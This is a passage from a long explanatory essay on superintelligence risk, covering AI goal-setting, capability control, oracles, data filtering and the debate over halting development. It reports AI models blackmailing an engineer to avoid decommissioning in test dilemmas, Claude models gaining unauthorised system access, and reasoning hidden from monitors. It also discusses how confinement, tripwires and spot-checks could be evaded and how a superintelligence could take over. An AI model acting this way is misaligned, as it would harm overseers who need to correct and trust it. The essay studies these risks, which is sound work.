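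Reaching the goal would not necessarily satisfy such an agent either. Bostrom considers an AI that wants only to make 32 paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it counted them correctly, so it might go on acquiring resources in order to check. Suppose that a theorem-proving agent is 99.9 per cent sure its proof is sound, and that covering a continent with computers would raise this to 99.99 per cent. If nothing else matters to it, it should build the computers. The argument fails if the extra checking has a downside that the agent cares about.

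Some recent events resemble the Riemann story more closely than the proof does. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The AI in the Riemann story has the same fault, but people could still deal with the consequences of these incidents.

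### Four ways to choose a machine's motives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts methods of motivation selection into four groups. The most obvious is direct specification, in which programmers write down rules for the AI to follow or an outcome for it to pursue. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are a famous example of rules, and his stories are largely about how they go wrong. A rule against harming people needs a definition of harm that works in situations nobody has foreseen. Specifying an outcome is no easier. A superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom uses the term perverse instantiation for cases where an AI follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

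Domesticity means giving the AI modest goals, which avoids the need to write down everything people value. Its goal might be only to answer questions, for example, while having as little effect on the world as possible. A domesticated AI would have no motive to escape, whereas a confined one might. A small effect is hard to define because every action changes something, if only the positions of some air molecules. The AI therefore needs a measure that separates important changes from trivial ones. A modest goal can also lead to a drastic plan, as in the example of the 32 paperclips.

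Augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a person or an emulation of one, and makes it more intelligent, so nobody has to define decency. But people are not reliably decent when they acquire great power, and Bostrom warns that copying or enhancing a mind could corrupt its values. The method also can't be used for an AI that programmers build from nothing. Language models are an intermediate case because they pick up human attitudes from text.

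The last group is indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a procedure for discovering the right values and leave the AI to carry it out, rather than choosing its values themselves. They assume that a superintelligence would be better at discovering these values than they are.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, as long as our wishes then agreed. To explain "volition", he describes a man who wants a diamond and mistakenly asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. The man's volition is for box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI correct moral mistakes in the same way, and do so for all of humanity.

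The proposal has two attractions. It leaves room for moral progress. If eighteenth-century designers had written their own values into a superintelligence, they might have made slavery permanent. The proposal also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the machine, because the procedure would have the same result whoever started it.

The first difficulty with extrapolated volition is deciding whose wishes to count. Infants, future generations and animals all have a stake in the result, so leaving them out is a moral choice, which the designers have to make without the AI's help. People's wishes might also conflict, however much they learned. Somebody would then have to decide how much agreement is enough, and if the threshold were high, the AI might do almost nothing. A person's final wishes could even depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, in which case they have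 no single extrapolated volition for the AI to find.

Even if the procedure worked, it might produce something that appals us. A final human veto would guard against this, but it would also bring back the present-day judgement that the procedure was supposed to improve on. The programmers would still have to define "knew more" and "the people we wish we were" precisely enough for a machine, so a smaller version of the direct specification problem would remain. Predicting what billions of people would want after long reflection would presumably also require an extremely powerful AI, which would need safe motives while it worked out the answer.

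Nobody knows how to carry out such a procedure, and the idea is now used mostly to compare values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and that of an average person would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude. He remains very worried about future models.

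### Does intelligence bring a will to survive?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks this line of argument confuses intelligence with the instincts that happen to accompany it in people. Humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. A machine would have only the drives its designers gave it, so he sees no reason to expect it to try to preserve itself.

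Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replies that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. This answers LeCun's point about instincts. Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument easily, but that some adults in his audiences have angrily disputed it. Bostrom also grants that a machine may place no value on its own survival, but argues that it would often want to survive anyway to achieve some other goal.

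Still, the nephew may have accepted too much. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades without trying to avoid being switched off, because they search only for good moves in the game. Omohundro's conclusion follows only for a system that has goals about the wider world, expects to influence it over time and understands that it can be switched off. AI agents that run long projects come much closer to meeting these conditions than chess programs do. LeCun can also answer that designers should build in a goal that overrides self-preservation, which Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" allows. He and Omohundro disagree about how reliably designers can do that.

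Some researchers have tried to strengthen the argument with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain kinds of environment, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose a robot can turn left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which leads to a junction with three. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the best one lies to the right. With n outcomes on the right, the chance is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

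David Thorstad, who also criticised the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that these theorems do not establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. In the robot example, turning right keeps three outcomes available and harms nobody, which is far from disempowering humanity. Developers also do not assign goals at random, and a trained system need not behave optimally for any simple goal. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that the theorems describe a default, and that Bostrom made his case without them. That is fair, but the thesis is then a plausible generalisation about capable planners, without proof that the systems people train will fit it.

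### How far developers can instil goals today

Anthropic researchers tested this directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could serve an assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In one dilemma, an AI learns from company emails that an engineer is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. A model that chose blackmail reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve its goal, which is almost exactly Omohundro's argument.

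The researchers' explanation gives Omohundro less support, though. They think the model had too little safety training for acting on its own, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, a difference that a pure calculation about means and ends should not produce.

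The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
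| An AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most encouraging result because they hardly resemble the test. A human has the dilemma and the AI talks it through, yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely copied the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

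Training on examples that copied the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues state that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved and that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they did not test.

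Later evidence is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults, held up on tests that the agents had not optimised for and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But existing benchmarks could already measure all ten faults. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

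The appeal of the friendly AI programme is that good goals would hold in situations nobody has tested. Developers also need a way to tell whether they have succeeded in giving a model good goals, and one of their main methods, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. His team is now working on methods that look for bad motives in a model's internal activity.

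## The case for limiting what AI can do

The main attraction of capability control is that developers may be able to check what an AI system can do even when they cannot determine its goals. An engineer can see whether the system has an internet connection, which files it can open and whether a person must approve its purchases.

Many defenders of limits see them as a way to get AI's help with the goal problem. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* describes a "sweet spot" of AIs that cannot disempower humanity, given our countermeasures, but can still make civilisation much more competent. People could use such systems to work on checking the motives of stronger ones, and the limits would have to hold only until that research succeeded.

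However, a system's network connections are much easier to list than its abilities, because nobody knows every ability to look for, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test. The argument from inspection is therefore stronger for limits on a system's surroundings than for limits on the system itself.

### Bostrom's four methods

Bostrom divides capability control into confinement, incentives, stunting and tripwires, according to Danaher's summary for the IEET.

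Confinement restricts a system's channels to the world. Operators might remove devices such as robot arms, or limit the system's inputs and outputs, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. This assumes that the operators know every channel and that the people guarding the permitted ones will follow the rules. Bostrom doubts both assumptions, since a barrier may have weaknesses its builders never thought of, and a clever system could manipulate its guards. He also thinks perfect isolation is virtually impossible if anyone is to use the system.

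Incentive methods try to make cooperation a system's best choice without limiting its abilities. Bostrom's most interesting version uses cryptographic reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that developers create in advance and store securely. The developers would destroy the tokens if the AI tried to seize them. The AI's final goal is to receive these tokens, and each one is worth 99 per cent of everything it could still gain. Suppose misbehaving carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, while cooperating keeps the risk below 1 per cent. If everything the AI could still gain is worth 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all later ones together are worth 0.01. Misbehaving then has an expected value of at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802, even if the AI goes on to capture every later token. Cooperating has an expected value of more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from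 the next token alone, so even a 1 per cent chance of getting the later ones makes it the better choice.

The calculation works only for an AI that wants nothing but tokens, so someone would have to succeed at motivation selection before the method could be used. Bostrom also warns that the AI might take drastic precautions in case the people who hand out the tokens make a mistake, become incapacitated or lose power. He adds that people might be unable to judge whether the AI's work was good for them, in which case they would reward the wrong things.

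Stunting makes the system itself less able. Developers can run it on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict the data it learns from. They have to assume that some level of ability is both useful and safe, and that they can find it. Bostrom argues that a heavily stunted AI is just another piece of dumb software, while a lightly stunted one might overcome its handicap. His example of restricted data is an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry. A superintelligence might still infer a great deal about the rest of the world from those facts, or by reasoning alone.

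Tripwires shut a project down when they detect signs of danger, but restrict nothing until then. Some detect attempts to breach confinement. Others respond when a system improves suspiciously fast or when its internal processing changes in a worrying way, such as in how it represents its final goals. The method depends on danger giving a warning sign and on somebody acting on it. Bostrom considers tripwires useful during development, alongside other methods, but an advanced AI might get around one in a way nobody had foreseen. He also thinks developers might lose patience and weaken the tripwires if their project kept being stopped.

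### Oracles, tools and services

Developers could also avoid building a general agent and instead build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. He examined the idea with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), including how to measure an oracle's accuracy, which questions are safe to ask and how it might manipulate the people who consult it. They found considerable challenges even in this narrow design. An oracle affects the world through the people who follow its advice, so its plans can be dangerous even if it can't carry them out itself.

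The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he would recommend an oracle if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, because a simpler system would be more likely to stay under control. His own research, however, is mostly about machines that learn what people want.

A tool, in this debate, is software that shows people their options and leaves the decisions to them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this model in 2012 and gave Google Maps as an example, since it finds a route but doesn't drive the car. Unlike an oracle, a tool need not have any goal, not even giving good answers. Bostrom replied that a program with no goals could still be dangerous if it searched widely enough for solutions, because it might find one that its users had not foreseen and would not want.

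Eric Drexler, who had suggested confining superhuman machines decades earlier, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test software. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including improving AI, without any of them having broad goals or making long-term plans. Drexler's proposal fits well with Hanson's picture of thousands of teams improving different modules. Its weakness is that somebody could connect the services into an agent, and companies have commercial reasons to do so.

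### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is "Scientist AI", from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities. Its world model would propose theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely a given answer is to be true. The system could help human scientists, check the actions of other AIs or assist research on building a safe superintelligence.

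Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles an oracle. Their follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains that earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Because language models learn to imitate people, including people who lie or want power, the paper proposes that developers convert most training text from "X" into "someone wrote X". The system would have to explain why a person wrote X and estimate, among other things, whether X is true.

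The Scientist AI would also learn from a fixed set of data, so training would never reward a prediction for its effects. A forecaster whose rewards depend on later events might learn to make its forecasts come true, for example by publishing an election prediction that changes how people vote.

The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. In simplified form:

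Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality is close to being true by definition, so the strength of the safety argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give plausible reasons, rather than measurements, for expecting them to be. They also describe what the conversion of training text must achieve but don't supply a complete method for doing it.

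The argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Even if the predictor has no goals, a user could pursue one by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to achieve it, carrying out the answer and reporting back. The 2025 paper proposes that a second copy of the system estimate the harm from each answer and withhold the answer if the estimate exceeds some threshold, but it also says that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

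### Does the AI have any way to take over?

All these methods and designs raise the question of whether the AI has any option that leads to takeover. Carlsmith calls work on this question option control. In his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. People can try to prevent this by changing how the AI values its options (motivation selection) or which options it has (option control). If they could close every route to takeover, even an AI with terrible goals could not take over.

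An AI's options depend on its abilities and its environment. The same model can do more if it has a company's passwords, and more still if computer security is poor everywhere else. People can therefore restrict a model without making it less intelligent, by improving security inside the laboratory or by preparing governments to respond if a system escapes.

Carlsmith worries most that an advanced AI might use strategies that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise while they were under way. Even reviewers who would recognise a bad action might check too few actions or respond too slowly. If they check one action in a thousand at random, and an AI needs only five bad ones, there is a 99.5 per cent chance (0.999⁵) that they will check none of the five.

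Carlsmith thinks closing off such strategies would take superhuman help, probably from other AIs. Trustworthy AIs might help a lot, but relying on them would be "extremely dicey" if they might collude with the system they were watching. Cutting back the system's own abilities has a more basic limit, because an AI that no longer greatly outperforms people at nearly everything is no longer a superintelligence. Carlsmith therefore considers option control most promising for earlier systems, and thinks developers will probably need a mature science of motivation by the time they build a full superintelligence. Making takeover harder could still help at that stage, since a lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to try.

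He also discusses a modern form of Bostrom's incentives, in which people offer an AI something in return for cooperating. They could offer computing power or help with whatever it asks for, if they can verify its good behaviour. Unlike the reward tokens, this does not require designers to choose the AI's final goal, because instrumental convergence means that almost any AI would have a use for what people offer. But the AI has to believe that people will keep their side of the deal, and one that could easily take everything has little reason to accept a share. Such deals look more promising for an AI with short-term or easily satisfied wants than for one that always wants more.

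### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers now put stunting by data restriction into practice by filtering dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. A model trained only to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge. If its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two listed terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total training computation. The filtered models had much less knowledge of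 biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

Filtering training data can be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because many safeguards get weaker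 as models improve.

The main question is how easily someone can put the knowledge back. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is 20 times as much, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the text the model had originally trained on.

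Filtering has had similar results in protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on data without viral proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, but retraining restored the lost ability for about 80 dollars, even in the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars for someone with suitable data and the necessary skills. Filtering that makes a model "ten times as resistant" can therefore still be very cheap to reverse. It protects much better when the developer keeps the weights private, since outsiders then can't retrain the model freely.

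These experiments mostly test whether a person could restore the knowledge. Bostrom worried that the AI might recover it alone, and some evidence suggests this is realistic. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models made good use of passages containing the answers, so filtering offers much less protection when a system has a search engine.

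Another difficulty is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that suppressing dangerous knowledge damages related legitimate expertise. They mark hazardous sentences during training and teach the model to give hazardous answers only when the mark is present. In their tests, refusal became more selective the more the model knew about the hazardous subject. However, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, so ignorance does not always make refusal harder. Marking is also a poor safeguard if the worry is what the model itself might do with the knowledge it keeps.

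A possible compromise is to keep hazardous knowledge in a separable part of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves it into components that developers can remove before release, while authorised users get a version that includes them. Most of the removal's effect lasted through further ordinary training.

### Bounding knowledge and control instead of intelligence

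A position paper from November 2026 recommends leaving intelligence alone and limiting knowledge and control. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, given fixed knowledge and computing power. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running experiments or gaining new permissions, and control is the set of actions it can take. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, combines them like this:

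Competence = (intelligence × knowledge × control) + (knowledge × control) + control

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Halving control halves the total, while halving intelligence affects only the first term. A system that controls nothing has no effect, however intelligent it is, but an unintelligent agent with great power can do enormous damage. The formula expresses Luuk's view of what matters and is not evidence for it.

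Luuk's evidence is mainly about time. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and experimental results it depended on. A superintelligence would likewise have to wait for experiments. Luuk simulates an agent that picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the agent chooses a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r. With r = 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become. In a simulated digital environment, adding compulsory approvals cut the advantage from 8.6 to 2.8, because the more intelligent agent wasted little time on other things and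 so spent most of its time waiting for them.

The ceiling follows from the assumption that every test takes the same time whoever designs it. A much more intelligent system might invent a quicker test, or learn from existing data what others would need a new experiment to discover. Luuk says that the simulation only illustrates his argument and leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence might infer a lot from very little. Luuk replies that such inferences still need checking, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. This is a good reply for particle physics, but a plan to deceive someone doesn't require that kind of experiment.

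Luuk also argues that limits on intelligence are redundant. In a fast takeoff, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and in a slow one, limits on knowledge and control would have time to work. But developers could limit intelligence in advance, just as they could limit knowledge and control. He argues more convincingly that developers will resist reducing a system's intelligence because that makes it less useful, and that doing so wouldn't stop a less intelligent system from having too much power.

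He accepts that digital work is an exception, since software experiments can run at computer speed. The exception is large because much of the work of improving AI is digital. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys or approval from several people before a system can take a critical action.

### An example from drug design

Suppose a drug company wants a highly capable AI to answer its chemists' questions about which molecules might treat a disease. Proposals to limit what AI can do would affect this use very differently.

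| Method | What the system would lose | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Internet access and direct links to laboratory machines | Staff must bring in new research and carry out results by hand |
| Incentives | No abilities | Small, but the company may need years of trials to know which answers deserve a reward |
| Filtered data | Knowledge of dangerous viruses and poisons | Weaker work on antiviral drugs and side effects |
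| Tripwires | Everything, once an alarm goes off | Innocent questions about toxicity may stop the project |
| Separate services | Any overview of the whole project | Chemists must combine the results themselves |
| Scientist AI | The ability to pursue a research plan of its own | People or other software must manage the research |
| Limits on control | The power to order or make a compound without approval | A delay at each approval |

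Limits on control are probably the best trade-off here. Making and testing a compound takes weeks or longer anyway, so a day's wait for approval hardly matters. The drawbacks of filtering depend much more on the company's business. A firm working on heart disease could manage without most of virology, whereas one working on antivirals would lose the knowledge it was paying for. Every firm needs to know what makes a compound poisonous, so a filter that removed all of toxicology would make the system worse at designing safe drugs. A removable component could help, but the company would have to decide which chemists to trust with the full version.

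All these versions would still give advice. A chemist can reject a molecule that looks dangerous, but a system far better at chemistry might propose one whose effects no chemist could predict. The company would then have to test the molecule cautiously or do without it. The more the company insisted on understanding each answer, the less it would gain from a system more intelligent than its staff.

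## The case for not building superintelligence yet

Limits work best on systems well short of superintelligence, and nobody can yet verify that a superintelligence would have good goals. Some people conclude that developers should not build one until they can either limit it effectively or verify that its goals are good. In *The Problem*, an online statement of its position, MIRI grants that people could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact, but it would then be useless. Companies want superintelligence because it could change the world, so MIRI expects them to give it the access it needs to do so.

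### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known defence of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis: if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Together, the book and MIRI's statement make this argument:

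1. AI will pass the human level, because no law of physics prevents it and companies are trying hard to get there.
2. A superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently, because difficult long-term projects require that.
3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers wanted.
4. It will achieve those goals more easily without people in the way.
5. It will be able to get rid of them.
6. Developers will not get a second try, since the first failure kills everyone.
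7. Nobody should therefore build it until people know how to make it safe.

A system can pursue a goal persistently without having feelings. Saying that the chess program Stockfish wants to win means only that it finds another way whenever its opponent blocks the first.

The claim about wrong goals rests on how developers make modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until a model gives good answers, without knowing what the numbers encode, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grow these systems rather than design them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their main analogy, which is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. An AI that learned to earn people's approval might likewise end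 up with a goal that only partly overlaps with their welfare. Given enough power, it might drug them to make them express happiness.

People would then be in the position of orangutans, whose forests we clear without wishing them harm. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book doesn't explain why humans haven't eliminated monkeys, when doing so might serve human aims better. The obvious answer is that some people care about monkeys, so the argument again depends on whether a superintelligence would care about us.

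MIRI argues that a superintelligence would win any conflict. It imagines one as being at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. It admits that experiments would slow them down. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. For instance, AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and by then the world might contain billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on our side.

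MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively. That is a lot of confidence for an argument with four steps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's thesis into four claims that must all hold. If each were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be 66 per cent likely (0.9⁴). That would still be terrifying, but the book's title implies something closer to certainty.

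### Would there be only one try?

Critics have attacked the claim about goals, which *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls "barely justified". Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and devise new tests. The experiments on Claude partly support both sides, because good behaviour carried over to new situations after some kinds of training but not after others.

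The most disputed premise is that developers get only one try. If they could find and correct mistakes in a weaker system, bad goals would be a more ordinary engineering problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to kill everyone operates under different conditions from one that could. They compare relying on tests of the weaker system to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars.

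Clara Collier, who wrote the review in Asterisk, thinks this argument works only with a fast takeoff, which the book's introduction covers in two sentences. If AI improves in small steps, each system resembles the one before and people can learn as they go. LeCun expects this kind of gradual progress. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he thinks developers will first build something as smart as a cat, then work upwards, adding guardrails along the way. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff.

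He is partly right. Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could take over if it tried, and nobody will have seen how such a system behaves when it can succeed. But if that system is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, evidence about the predecessor is a much better guide to how it will behave. The argument for serious danger therefore still holds if takeoff is slow, but the argument for near-certain doom mostly doesn't.

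*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defence of the book, argues that present safety work is relevant but insufficient. In the comments, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it will stay insufficient, even with extra time and help from AI nearly as capable as the systems people fear. He has put the risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent and favours doing many things at once, including slowing an intelligence explosion. Another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not justify putting the risk at 90 per cent.

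Kraus also doubts that the world would head into disaster without noticing the danger. In the book's story, a company does no real safety tests on an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Claude helped to prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic does test Claude's safety, however imperfectly.

### Three different demands

People who want to stop or slow the development of superintelligence are asking for different things. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban that would end only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports polling in which 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent supported the status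 quo. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree.

A permanent ban would have no such conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, under which each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". Despite this wording, MIRI wants the halt to last only until people can make superintelligence safe, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to help the world through the eventual transition.

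The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a better argument for never building superintelligence. He compares permanent control of one to a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work forever while the system kept learning, changing and meeting malicious people. If he is right, nobody could ever meet the conditions of the October statement. But physics rules out perpetual motion machines, and we know of no similar law that prevents a mind from staying benevolent.

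*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks for much less. It calls on the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. None of them has to slow down now, which probably helps explain why so many competitors signed. MIRI's most urgent request is similar. It wants an "off switch", the systems and infrastructure that governments would need to halt frontier AI projects if they decided to. Someone who opposes a ban today could still support building the means to impose one.

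### Christiano's warning

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and safety committee. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die". He puts the overall risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and says these numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a model.

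He gives two reasons. First, he thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that six months of automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than there has been since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He says recent incidents suggest that this risk is no longer just theoretical.

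The warning attracted attention partly because it came from Christiano. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. One commenter on his statement remembers him and Yudkowsky as the field's two leading thinkers for much of the past decade, and Christiano as the one who thought alignment was relatively easy. But he always had concerns, and wrote in 2016 that he was extremely unhappy with "a significant risk of trouble". His view has changed most on how soon and how fast the trouble could come.

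He still disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do. He has taken an oversight role at a company trying to build the technology, and he thinks developers can reduce the risk considerably themselves, including by slowing down when necessary. He also wants domestic and international coordination.

### What delay would cost

Singularitarians think superintelligence is likely and would be good for humanity if people guided it well. Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, thinks it will transform every part of life, including death. Yudkowsky once shared this enthusiasm, and in 2000 he founded an institute, now called MIRI, to build a superintelligence. The journalist John Horgan has called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Kurzweil replies that he bases his forecasts on data about the growth of computing. A forecast in which its believers escape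 death deserves extra suspicion. But if superintelligence could cure ageing, each year without it would mean a great many preventable deaths.

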